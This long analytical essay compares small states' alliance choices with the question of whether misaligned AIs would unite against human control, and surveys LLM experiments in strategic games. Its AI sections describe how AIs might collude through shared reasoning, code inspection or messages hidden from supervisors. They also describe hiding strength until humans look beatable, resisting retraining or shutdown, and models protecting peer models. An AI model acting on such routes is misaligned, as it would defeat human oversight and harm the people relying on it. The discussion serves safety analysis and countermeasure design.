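The Philippines and Vietnam both have territorial disputes with China in the South China Sea but have responded differently. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and in 2023 it raised the number of its bases open to American forces from five to nine. This is balancing, although the previous president had leaned towards China. Vietnam borders China, which invaded it in 1979, and has no defence treaty with the United States. It has repaired its relations with China and, since the start of 2025, signed partnerships with the European Union, Britain and several Asian and Pacific countries, according to 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asian states are looking for options*. The difference fits Kuik's rule, since only the Philippines has an ally bound by treaty to defend it.

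### Very small states and shelter

To hedge, a state needs something to bargain with, and the smallest states often have little. The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson argues that such states need shelter, which can be political, economic or cultural. A protector lowers the risk of a crisis, helps during one and pays for some of the recovery afterwards. In return, the small state gives up some freedom of action.

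When American shelter failed, Iceland looked for help elsewhere. American forces left the country in 2006. By the time its banks collapsed in 2008, the American central bank had opened credit lines to Denmark, Norway and Sweden but not to Iceland. Iceland borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours, and in 2009 it applied to join the European Union. A later government dropped the application.

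The arrangement is more explicit in the Pacific. Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia let the United States control their defence and keep other countries' forces out. Their citizens may live and work in the United States, and in 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion for the three countries over twenty years. Schroeder would probably count this as bandwagoning, but Walt would not.

### Arab alignments after 2011

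The uprisings of 2011 weakened several Arab governments, and Iran gained influence in Syria, Iraq and Yemen. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey and Israel all had reasons to want Iran contained, and together they were much stronger. The four never formed an alliance against Iran, although Walt's theory would predict one.

Their rulers also feared one another's ideas. Turkey supported the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the Saudi monarchy saw as a threat. The Egyptian president had come to power by overthrowing a Brotherhood government, so he was unlikely to join Turkey. He also had some sympathy for Syria's ruler, an ally of Iran who was fighting Islamist rebels. Egypt depended heavily on Saudi money, but in October 2016 it voted for a Russian resolution on Syria at the Security Council. Saudi Arabia's state oil company suspended shipments to Egypt.

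Some governments resisted Iran. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates went to war in Yemen in 2015 against the Houthis, a movement with Iranian support, and the Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel in 2020. But in 2017 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt imposed a blockade on Qatar, which turned to Turkey for troops and to Iran for airspace. In 2023 Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran in an agreement that China helped to broker. States in this period balanced, sought shelter and accommodated, and sometimes the same state did more than one of these within a few years. This record counts against the expectation that a common enemy is enough to produce a coalition. As with Jordan's alliance of 1957, Walt's theory can explain much of the record only if a rival ideology counts as a threat.

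The 2026 war with Iran brought the Gulf states closer to the United States, their main protector. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar made new agreements with Washington during the war but still regarded trade with China and other partnerships as necessary insurance.

### Finland and Sweden

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended two of the longest records of non-alignment in Europe. For years, only about a quarter of Finns wanted to join NATO. Support rose to 53 per cent within days of the invasion and 76 per cent in May, according to polls by the broadcaster Yle. Finland and Sweden applied together that month. Finland joined in April 2023, but Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until March 2024.

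Both of Kuik's conditions applied. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which had just attacked another neighbour, and NATO offered a credible promise of defence. The wait for membership was the period of greatest danger, but it was safer than usual because Britain undertook to help Finland and Sweden if Russia attacked them before they joined, and much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine.

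Finland and Sweden's decision to join NATO is a clear case of balancing by Walt's definition, and they changed policy quickly once the threat from Russia was plain. Like the founding of NATO in 1949, it gives less support to Waltz's theory, because the two countries joined an alliance led by the world's strongest state. NATO's members together spent more than ten times as much on defence as Russia.

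Other states responded differently to the same war. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the remaining EU members outside NATO, do not border Russia and did not apply to join the alliance. Georgia, which Russia had invaded in 2008, stayed out of the Western sanctions. Belarus let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory. Kazakhstan stayed in its alliance with Russia but did not recognise the annexation of Ukrainian land. The states around Russia therefore include cases of balancing, hiding, bandwagoning and hedging, and NATO's willingness to admit a state probably explains much of the variation.

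### American pressure in 2025 and 2026

The explanations for why no coalition formed against the United States predict different responses if it becomes weaker or more threatening. By 2025, its lead in military spending had shrunk and it was openly pressuring its allies.

Several analysts have looked for responses to dominant powers in UN General Assembly votes. Focaldata's *Mapping the new geopolitical axis* finds a shift away from the United States and towards China, mainly because European countries now vote less like the United States. But Focaldata's polling suggests that Europeans are not changing sides. Only 4 per cent of British respondents and 7 per cent of French ones preferred aligning with China to aligning with the European Union or the United States.

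Voting records are also a weak guide to relations between two countries. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) compares them with a measure built from events between pairs of countries and finds an average correlation of only 0.06 after the 1960s (1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated). The Gulf states, for example, vote much like China, but when *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering of Heterogeneous UNGA Voting* (2026) combined votes with other data, it consistently placed the United Arab Emirates in the American group.

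A change in voting similarity also does not show which country moved. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia and North Korea against a resolution on Ukraine that most European countries supported. AlterNet's *Trump's 'America First' bluster*, which summarises an analysis by The Guardian, lists North Korea and Iran among the countries that have moved towards the United States. The United States bombed Iran during the same presidency, so this movement can hardly mean military alignment.

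The tariffs of April 2025 are better evidence of how states respond to pressure, because the United States announced them for nearly every country at once. China retaliated in full. The European Union approved counter-tariffs and then suspended them, and most other governments negotiated separately. These countries formed no common front, although together they traded far more than the United States did. The German Marshall Fund's *Friends to All* (2025) describes how ASEAN's leaders, at their summit that October, accepted American market access and security cooperation while deepening their economic ties with China. These cases support Schroeder's side, but a tariff does not threaten a state's survival, so a theory about survival applies less to them.

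The dispute over Greenland, a Danish territory, came closer to a security threat. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of the island, then withdrew the threat within days. Lawfare reports that some European officials credit the withdrawal to their unity and firmness, after earlier attempts to accommodate Washington had failed. Falling American share prices may have mattered as much. Even so, this is one of the few recent cases in which weaker states united against the strongest one and got what they wanted. Walt said in The New Republic's *Donald Trump Has Lit a Global Match* that more such defiance was likely, because governments were learning that appeasement brought only further demands.

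European rearmament is the hardest response to classify. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. The spending helps the European members balance against Russia, satisfies an American demand, and prepares them to manage without the United States. A University of Maryland analysis calls this last purpose "allied hedging", in which states are unsure about their protector rather than their enemy. In 2006 Layne described a similar idea, "leash-slipping", in which allies build up their forces to gain independence from a hegemon that they do not expect to attack them. He counted this as a form of balancing. On a stricter definition, European rearmament is not balancing against the United States, since European governments were still trying to keep American troops on the continent.

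## The prediction that AIs would unite against humans

Waltz expected states with nothing else in common to unite against a dominant power, and some writers on AI risk expect AIs to unite against humans in the same way. The most detailed argument is in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. An AGI is an AI with broadly human abilities or better, and an AI is misaligned with someone if its goals conflict with theirs.

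The post argues against a proposal to control such AIs by building several, having them supervise one another and rewarding any that report a plot. The proposal's supporters reason that AIs with conflicting goals have no loyalty to each other and so no reason to conspire.

### The argument step by step

1. Several AIs of similar ability exist, and their goals conflict with humanity's and with each other's.
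2. Each would gain more by taking control from humans and dividing the proceeds than by helping humans stay in charge.
3. The AIs can trust one another enough to make that bargain.
4. Humans can neither join the bargain nor outbid it.
5. The AIs therefore combine against humans, despite their differences.

The second step depends on how likely the AIs are to succeed. Suppose ten AIs could seize something worth 100 and share it equally, and that a failed attempt leaves them with nothing. If the attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, taking part is worth 8 on average to each AI, so an AI should turn down a guaranteed reward of 7 for reporting the plot. At 60 per cent, taking part is worth only 6, so it should report. The post treats any human reward as trivial next to a share of the galaxy. That is reasonable if the AIs are almost sure to win, but much less so while humans are the stronger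 side.

For the third step, the post describes three ways AIs could come to trust each other. One relies on similar reasoning. Better thinkers should converge on the same methods because there is only one world to predict. Each AI could therefore work out what the others will do by examining its own thinking. Under logical decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. The AIs could then reach a bargain without communicating, like two criminals who know each other so well that they separately invent the same alibi.

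The second way is for AIs to inspect each other's code and build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. The third is to hide messages in ordinary text or code, where human supervisors would not notice them.

Similar reasoning is the least convincing of the three, except for copies of one model. Two AIs that reason the same way can still choose differently because their goals and prospects differ. A joint successor would be far more useful because it would solve the commitment problem that broke up so many alliances between states. States could not build a common ruler that each could check in advance. But the AIs would have to trust each other while building the successor, and the post concedes that one of them might try to sabotage it.

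The fourth step is that humans can't take part in these deals, because they do not share the AIs' reasoning and cannot yet specify their own values precisely enough to check whether an AI has them. An AI that had solved this problem could give humans the solution, but it would then have to share the gains with them too. If humans forced it to answer, it could give them a false solution that they couldn't recognize as false.

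The post treats all this as plausible but does not rely on it. It argues more broadly that strong parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak, so their bargains tend to leave the weak out. It gives the hypothetical example of a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The colonisers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet constantly, recognise the scheme and make a deal at the tribe's expense.

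### Replies to the argument

Some critics deny that AIs and humans would naturally form opposing sides. If every AI wants power for its own purposes, then every other agent, human or AI, is both a rival and a possible ally, and coalitions could form with humans and AIs on both sides. Defenders of the prediction answer that humans are different because they can switch AIs off. An AI might prefer another AI's victory to being shut down, even if it would get only part of what it wanted.

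This prediction is close to Walt's view that states balance against the greatest threat, and it has the same weakness. States facing a common danger have often feared a neighbour more than that danger. The Greeks helped Rome against Macedon, and Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey and Israel never combined against Iran. Similarly, an AI's closest competitor for computing power or for its job may well be another AI.

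A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that some AIs will be partly aligned with humans. These AIs would have an obvious coalition to join, based on humanity's interests, and the misaligned AIs would have to form an opposing one. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis. The comparison is poor, since the Soviet Union fought on the Allied side only after Germany attacked it, and most of Europe's small democracies began the war as neutrals. But the argument doesn't depend on it. If even a few capable AIs share some human goals, they have a reason to refuse to unite with other AIs against humans.

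The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that several powerful AIs would be safer than one. If each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. Humans might also keep some influence inside a coalition of AIs, as small states do among larger ones. The main danger they see is a long war between AIs in which humans are civilian casualties.

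Their argument depends on the AIs being independent of one another. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of twenty is aligned is 88 per cent when they are developed separately, but still only 10 per cent when they are copies of one model. The comparison with small states is also less comforting than it sounds, because a small state's choice seldom decides a war between great powers. Two friendly AIs out of twenty would be little protection if the other eighteen worked together.

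Rival AIs might not survive long enough to form coalitions. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks the second as soon as it can. Several AIs survive only if preparing the attack takes longer than the second AI's delay in arriving plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. If the second AI arrives 30 days after the first and needs 10 days to prepare, its defence is ready on day 40. An attack that takes 20 days to prepare would then leave one AI in control, while one that takes 50 days would come too late. However, the model rules out bargaining, and the LessWrong argument is entirely about bargaining.

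Another comment under the post objects that companies need not run AIs in a way that lets them conspire. A program can ask an AI for one thing, such as a treatment plan for a hospital patient, then erase its memory of the task. The AI would not know who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. This is a sensible precaution, but companies also run agents that work for long periods and can leave messages for each other. Cotra (2026) reports in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found ways to communicate and cooperate, and did not leave the work to others.

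The most useful objection may be that AIs would need some of the same tools to trust each other that humans need to oversee them. If one AI can read another's goals from its code, a company can probably use the same method, or an AI it trusts, to look for plots. If AIs can recruit each other by message, humans can send false invitations and see which AIs accept. The post assumes that only the AIs understand the method, in which case the objection fails. The objection is much stronger for AIs of roughly human ability.

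### Dividing the weak and resisting the strong

In the post's tribe example, a weak tribe faces two stronger nations. Its other examples, such as oligarchs who exploit a population they all live off, have the same structure. Balance-of-power theory concerns the opposite situation, in which weak parties face a strong one. The prediction that AIs will unite therefore combines two predictions. AIs would have to balance against humans while humans are dominant, but if AIs became dominant, they would only have to agree on how to divide what humans have.

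The history of colonisation bears on the second prediction. A commenter on the post objected that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, and that Native American peoples fared very differently from one another, partly because of which colonisers they allied with. Others reply that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up most of Africa and much of Asia.

Each description is accurate for a different time. In eighteenth-century North America, the Iroquois obtained goods and concessions from Britain and France while the two were rivals. After France gave up Canada in 1763, the Iroquois had only Britain to deal with and much less bargaining power. In Africa, the Europeans bargained more with each other. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to settle rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler had a seat. By 1914 only Ethiopia and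 Liberia were outside European control. Ethiopia had bought weapons from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army in 1896.

Rivalry among strong powers can therefore protect a weak people that has something to offer and can defend itself, but not reliably. As the partitions of Poland show, great powers can divide a weaker state without being friendly to each other. This evidence supports the post's warning about AIs that are much stronger than humans, but it doesn't show that weaker AIs would unite against stronger humans.

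### What an AI could do instead of balancing

AIs under human dominance would have roughly the same options as weaker states. An AI could hide by doing its assigned work and avoiding attention. It could seek shelter with one company or government, accepting control in return for computing power and continued operation. It could bandwagon by helping humans detect and contain other AIs. Or it could try to transcend the conflict by asking for legal protection. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, partly to give them an alternative to fighting.

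Even if AIs have goals that conflict with humanity's, it therefore does not follow that they would resist together. Belgium did not want German domination in 1939, but it chose neutrality. Anyone who predicts joint resistance also has to explain why the AIs would not prefer another option, such as hiding or bandwagoning.

But a weaker state that hides may still turn on the stronger one when it sees a chance. In 1808 Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men, and Prussia responded by training extra reserves in rotation. A French official who judged Prussia by its treaties would have thought it safe, but Prussia and Austria turned on Napoleon in 1813, once he looked beatable.

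Some states submit without waiting for a chance to rebel. Vietnam deferred to China for centuries and fought mainly when China tried to rule it. Denmark stayed on Napoleon's side until January 1814, long after most of his other allies had left. Submission is weak evidence of whether a state is content or resentful, because both kinds of state can behave the same way while resistance is hopeless. Obedience would also be weak evidence of an AI's attitude toward human control if the AI expected humans to catch and correct any disobedience.

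### How the forecast depends on the comparison

Suppose twenty different AIs are deciding whether to resist human control, and resistance can succeed only if at least ten of them join. None of the historical studies gives a percentage that applies directly to this case, so the percentages in the table are invented to match each body of evidence's qualitative findings.

| Comparison | What the evidence supports | Assumed share that resists | AIs that resist |
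|---|---|---|---|
| Walt's Middle Eastern decisions, if every AI takes a side | Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. | 80% | 16 |
| The same decisions, if half the AIs take no side | Walt's list leaves out states that joined no alliance. | 80% of those taking a side | 8 |
| Schroeder's European cases | Most states did not balance. | 30% | 6 |
| Great powers facing a land power with over a third of military strength | They had a strong tendency to balance. | 70% | 14 |
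| Great powers facing a weaker leading land power | They had no particular tendency to balance. | 20% | 4 |
| Great powers facing a leading sea power | They allied with it more often than against it. | 10% | 2 |

Across the six comparisons, the forecast number of AIs that would resist ranges from two to sixteen, and it is high enough in only two of them. Averaging the forecasts would hide this disagreement, so a forecaster has to decide which states the AIs would most resemble.

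Walt's states usually had a superpower to turn to. An AI would have that option only if an outsider could protect it, such as a foreign government that offered it computers beyond its owner's reach. Without such a protector, AIs look more like Schroeder's weak states. The great-power results would apply to AIs strong enough to affect the outcome, but for now humans own the chips and power stations that AIs need. That puts the human share of strength well above the 45 per cent or so at which Fiammenghi expected resistance to become pointless.

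The best historical comparison could change over time. As companies and armies hand more work to AIs, the human share of power would fall, and it could pass through the range in which great powers have tended to unite against a leader. A forecast based on Schroeder's cases might be right for years and then quickly fail, as a forecast in 1811 that Prussia would keep submitting to Napoleon would have failed in 1813.

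Whether humans resemble sea powers depends on what they do with their dominance. Humans who only wanted AIs' work might resemble the market-seeking sea powers that Levy and Thompson describe, since both sides could gain from the exchange. But humans can also rewrite an AI's goals, which gives them more complete control than any land power has had over its neighbours.

### Five conditions applied to AIs

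| Condition | Among states | Among AIs under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | With many possible members, each has more reason to leave the work to others. | Many different AIs would have the same problem. Copies of one model might act as a single member. |
| Equality | A weak state may fear a strong ally as well as the common enemy. | Newer models are usually more capable, so an older one might only exchange human control for a newer model's. |
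| Communication | Envoys were slow, and Qin broke up alliances with bribes and rumours. | AIs can exchange messages very quickly and may be able to hide them, but humans run the networks and can forge messages. |
| Ability to commit | No court could enforce a promise between states. | Inspecting code or building a joint successor might make promises believable. |
| What defeat means | Beaten states often survived and fought again. | Humans could delete or retrain a defeated AI, so it might have only one attempt. |

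Better communication and stronger commitments would make an alliance easier for AIs than it was for states, but inequality would make it harder. The number of AIs could help or hinder an alliance, depending on how many of them are copies.

Whether the risk of defeat deters AIs from resisting depends on how humans treat AIs that submit. In the earlier game with six weak states, hiding was the best choice for a state that saw a 20 per cent chance that exactly three others would resist and a 20 per cent chance that more would. That assumed a state that hid or sided with the strong state would be left with something worth having. If both choices are instead worth only 1 when the strong state wins, because it will soon replace the weak states anyway, hiding is worth 2.8 on average and siding with the strong state 1.4. Resisting is still worth 3.2, so it becomes the best choice.

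Humans could reduce this incentive by promising to treat obedient AIs better, for example by storing old models instead of deleting them. The AIs would have to believe the promise, but changes in relative strength make it difficult for either side to trust the other's promises. Goldstein analyses this problem with a standard bargaining model of war, in which two sides can fight over resources or agree to share them.

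Suppose the resources are worth 100, the AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each side 10. War is worth 20 to the AIs and 60 to humans, so any division that gives the AIs between 20 and 40 is better for both than war. Now suppose everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 60 per cent next year. War would then be worth 50 to them, and they could refuse any smaller share. Humans would be left with at most 50 next year, so they do better to fight now for 60. The AIs might promise to accept 30 next year as well, but they would have a reason to break that promise once they were stronger.

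The growing side therefore has a reason to hide, by waiting and looking weaker than it is. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more accurately and capping how fast they grow. Both would make sudden shifts in power less likely.

### Where the comparison weakens

The largest difference between states and AIs is that many AIs may be copies of one model. States influence each other's decisions, but no two governments run the same program. If twenty AIs decide independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of resisting, the share assumed for Schroeder's cases, the chance that at least ten resist is about 5 per cent. If they are copies that always choose alike, it is 30 per cent. With an assumed share of 80 per cent, copying instead lowers the chance that at least ten resist from almost 100 per cent to 80 per cent.

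Real copies would fall between these extremes, since they get different instructions and information. Different models may not be fully independent, because companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested acted to protect another model.

Humans may be able to change an AI's aims by retraining it, a power with no close parallel among states. Napoleon could depose a king or take a province, but he could not make the Prussians want what he wanted. A state that hides can expect to keep its aims until circumstances improve, but an AI may lose its aims in the next round of training. That makes waiting less attractive and could push a misaligned AI to act early, when it is more likely to fail. Retraining could also remove the conflict, if it works as intended.

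Waltz's theory also assumes that states want to survive. An AI might care about its own survival only as a means to some other goal, and accept a shutdown if its successor would pursue the same goal. It might also have no lasting goals outside the task it is doing. Balance-of-power theory would then be little help in predicting its behavior.

Humans are not a single hegemon. Companies compete, governments distrust each other, and each may want its own AIs to be stronger than its rivals'. An alliance of all AIs would have to include those working for rival companies and governments, and humans would have to overcome the same rivalries to respond. The Greek states that invited Rome in to deal with Macedon are a better guide than the coalition against Napoleon, with humans in the position of the Greeks.

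Humans also build the AIs and decide how many there are, what they know and whom they can contact. The closest historical equivalents are client states such as Westphalia, which Napoleon created in 1807 and gave to his brother. It supplied soldiers for his wars and collapsed when he lost Germany in 1813. Its record suggests that a state built to serve a hegemon will mostly do so while the hegemon is strong, but it is weak evidence of how a client would behave if its abilities grew faster than its maker's.

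### The reassuring reading

As long as humans are clearly stronger, nearly all the conditions that led states to hide or submit are present. A lone AI that resists will probably lose, and it has no outside power to protect it. Different AIs would have to act together without knowing how many others were willing or how many they needed.

The AIs would also have to keep their plans secret, which coalitions of states seldom had to do for long. A single informer could ruin an AI plot, whereas the alliance against Napoleon could survive a member's departure. If each of twenty different AIs has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that none reports it is only 36 per cent. Humans could raise the reward for reporting, keep different models apart and plant false conspirators. They could also read the AIs' messages and examine their thoughts, which Qin could not do to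 the rivals it kept divided.

Vietnam's long deference to China and the record of the sea powers suggest that a coalition would not have to form later either. If AIs do reasonably well under human control and share at least some human goals, most may never have a good reason to join a revolt. On this reading, humans have time to improve their alignment methods, and should use it to keep AIs different from one another and make cooperation worthwhile.

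### The alarming reading

The hegemons' record looks worse over a longer period. Napoleon's hold on his allies seemed firm until his defeat in Russia, and human control could look equally secure until a war, a security failure or a sudden jump in AI capabilities made resistance more likely to succeed. AIs could react much faster than the governments that turned on Napoleon in 1813, and copies of one model would not need envoys to learn each other's intentions. By then, humans might also depend on AIs to run the systems meant to contain AIs.

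Conflict may also not require AIs to unite. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses Δ for an AI's incentive to seize power. Its formal results cover only one AI and one human, but it conjectures that if Δ is zero or more for even one of several AIs, every equilibrium involves some conflict. If so, one such AI would be enough for conflict even if all the others hid or helped humans. The paper recommends international agreements, and perhaps jointly monitored off-switches, so that no human faction can gain by using an AI against another faction.

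Goldstein adds that AIs could do serious damage with little coordination, by fighting something like a guerrilla war inside existing states. They could also build up to larger joint action, starting with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pooling money and setting up their own police forces. Each step would look less dangerous than a revolt, and some humans would probably profit from it.

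Human rivalry makes this worse. A government that gives its AIs more freedom in order to keep up with a rival makes much the same choice as the Greek states that asked Rome for help. That choice may be reasonable for the government even if it is disastrous for humans as a whole.

Both readings predict much the same behaviour from AIs while humans are plainly stronger, so a long period of obedience would not show which is right.

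## How language models choose between balancing and its alternatives

Researchers have given language models some of the choices that weaker states face. In these studies, a model may advise a state, play a state in a game, or act on its own behalf while doing a task. Advice shows which policy the model recommends for someone else, and a model's moves in a game partly reflect the goals that the experimenter gave it. Only studies in which a model acts on its own behalf bear directly on how AIs would respond to human control, and there is much less evidence of that kind.

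### Advice to states

The Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI built the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) to test what models recommend to governments. The researchers gave seven models 400 invented problems, 100 of them about alliances. One of the two answers to each alliance problem was always balancing, by arming or by joining other states. The other was bandwagoning in 36 problems, power maximisation (building up strength to dominate) in 33, and buck-passing in 31. The researchers swapped different countries into each problem, making an average of about 120 versions per problem, and told the models to answer with a single letter.

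The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All seven chose balancing more than 70 per cent of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They chose power maximisation least often, with Qwen2 having the highest rate at 6.7 per cent of its answers. The researchers later tested DeepSeek-V3, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that it stood out only on questions about escalating a conflict. All eight models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

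A share above 70 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because a model that answered at random would choose balancing half the time. Jensen and colleagues warn that the high figure partly reflects the presence of balancing in every question. The total also combines three comparisons, in which the alternative to balancing is power maximisation, bandwagoning or buck-passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, a model chooses power maximisation in 3 of 33 problems, bandwagoning in 12 of 36 and buck-passing in 12 of 31. It has balanced in 73 per cent of all the problems but bandwagoned in a third of those that allowed it.

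The choice of countries and options also favours balancing. Where a problem did not depend on geography, the researchers used the 40 states that spend most on their armed forces, the states theorists most expect to balance. None of the problems included shelter, hedging or shared rules as options. Buck-passing, the option closest to hiding, was available in fewer than a third of the problems.

In the published example, one great power has recently dominated the world and a second state is challenging it. A neighbour of the challenger must decide whether to balance against the challenger or join it. According to the problem, successful balancing would bring "minimal changes in the global order", so the dominant power would keep its position. If humans are the dominant power and a rebellious AI is the challenger, balancing means helping humans contain the AI. A preference for balancing in problems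 like this one is therefore not evidence that a model would side against humans.

The two answers in that example also begin with the words "balance" and "bandwagon". Models are trained on much of the literature on balancing, in which resistance is often the normal response and bandwagoning the risky one, so their answers may repeat that view. Jensen and colleagues kept most of their questions private so that later models would not be trained on them, but models have already learned the theory from the literature.

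The wording of the question may affect how models answer. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human participants in geopolitical simulations and found that the models rarely justified their actions by the need to balance power and mostly stressed stability and caution. The situations differed from the benchmark's, so the contrast is only suggestive. A better test would avoid the theory's terms and include cases where the textbook answer is wrong. In the earlier game with six weak states, for example, a state does better to hide once four others are resisting. A model that still joined the resistance might be following the textbook rather than the payoffs.

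### Play in an assigned role

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games of a security dilemma, a situation in which fear of being attacked can be enough to make either side attack. In each period, two copies of the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing. Peace was second best, a mutual attack was third, and doing nothing while the other attacked was worst.

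GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of four versions. In the basic version, the agents did not know how long the game would last and could not communicate. Each of the other three changed one thing. The table below shows the share of agents that attacked, calculated from Chupilkin's counts.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked | Wars with more than one attacker |
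|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 49% | 52% |
| A third agent | 81% | 62% | 78% |
| A known length of ten periods | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Public messages | 43% | 26% | 21% |

Adding a third agent made war more likely partly because one more player could attack, and partly because each agent attacked more often. Of the 231 wars, 203 began in the first period, before the agents could learn from each other's behaviour. Across the four versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war, against 33 per cent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the one with messages, but all its games ended in war when it knew how long they would last.

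Each agent also wrote a private explanation of its choice. In the basic version, agents argued in 51 per cent of these explanations that cooperation was worth trying because the game might continue, and they stressed the danger of an attack in 28 per cent. With a third agent, the share that stressed danger rose to 34 per cent. GPT-5 reasoned that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst." When the agents knew how long the game would last, they reasoned backwards from the end in 27 per cent of explanations, compared with about 1 per cent in the basic version. They argued that nobody has a reason to keep the peace in the last period, so nobody has one in the period before, and so on to the start.

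Messages led the agents to write more about trust. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance. Chupilkin cautions that the private entries are text the models generated under instructions and do not reliably show how they decided. Some of the reasoning is also textbook game theory, including Gemini's conclusion that attacking was the only "subgame-perfect" strategy.

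The players were equally strong and could not form alliances, so the game does not test balancing, but it is relevant to the trust that an alliance needs. Messages reduced attacks even though players did not have to keep their word, and cooperation stopped completely when players knew when the game would end. If AIs reasoned the same way about an alliance, they would find it harder to rely on a partner that knew when the partnership would end.

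The board game Diplomacy is closer to the problem of weaker states, because players can unite against a leader. Its seven players represent the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, then write their orders in secret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) includes two case studies of the model Kimi-K2. Playing France, it demanded that Italy, played by a weaker model, withdraw its troops. Italy kept to their agreements, and France invaded anyway. Playing Turkey, Kimi-K2 made concessions to Russia, played by the stronger model o3, and Russia eliminated Turkey within about two game years. Han Fei predicted much the same fate for states that gave in to Qin. But two games are too few to show how often models appease a stronger opponent, and "stronger" here refers to a model's skill, not its position on the board.

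*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) moved Diplomacy to China's Warring States period, with seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as the rival states. A state wins outright by taking 14 of the map's 27 supply centres, the territories that support armies, so the others have a reason to stop a leader. The instructions for each role draw on the *Han Feizi* and other old Chinese texts. That makes the roles more realistic but weakens the game as a test of balancing, because an agent playing one of Qin's neighbours knows how the real war ended and might resist Qin for that reason.

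Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated a dispute over Greenland in which several players faced a dominant one. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Canada and Russia. For five rounds, every player chose among eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or conceding. In the English-language games, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory, meaning military signals, economic pressure, aggressive statements or threats to leave an alliance. The share rose to 28.6 per cent when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and was 10.9 per cent when they stressed Greenland's right to decide its own future.

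The increase doesn't by itself show balancing, because the figures combine all six roles and count an American threat in the same way as a Danish military response to it. A Danish appeal to NATO, which is closer to external balancing, doesn't count as escalation. Adl and Williams also report that the United States gained concessions without coercion in 1.9 per cent of games. This might mean that Denmark and Greenland held firm, or that the model in the American role usually turned to pressure at some point.

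A more basic problem is that Adl and Williams could confirm only 2,185 of the 3,615 game files as the output of real models. The rest were artificial test runs or uncertain cases, including all the Danish and Chinese games. Those games made up 49 of the 58 in which the United States gained peacefully. The other 9 came from 2,037 English games, a rate of 0.4 per cent. The English results on escalation are more reliable, though about 15 per cent of the English files are also artificial or uncertain.

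None of these experiments reports how often the weaker players balanced, hid or bandwagoned. Adl and Williams recorded each player's actions and targets, so a researcher could sort the Danish, Greenlandic and Canadian moves towards the United States into those categories. Those counts would still describe only how models think Denmark or Canada would behave.

### Action on an agent's own behalf

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The agents did not represent states. The researchers called a grouping stable if no agent would choose to move. With a plain prompt, the agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8 per cent of attempts. The share rose to 58.4 per cent with an instruction to reason step by step, and to 73.2 per cent with a further instruction to compare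 the members' skills and the overhead of working together.

Guo and colleagues attribute much of the instability to agents giving different answers when asked the same question again. An agent repeated its answer 64 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 86 per cent with the most detailed one. If a grouping depends on five independent close decisions, the chance that all five stay the same is 11 per cent at the lower rate and 47 per cent at the higher. Copies of one model did not always form stable groupings more often than a mixture of models. With the detailed prompt, the share of stable groupings was 81 per cent for Claude alone and 79 per cent for GPT-4 alone, but 62 per cent for Llama alone.

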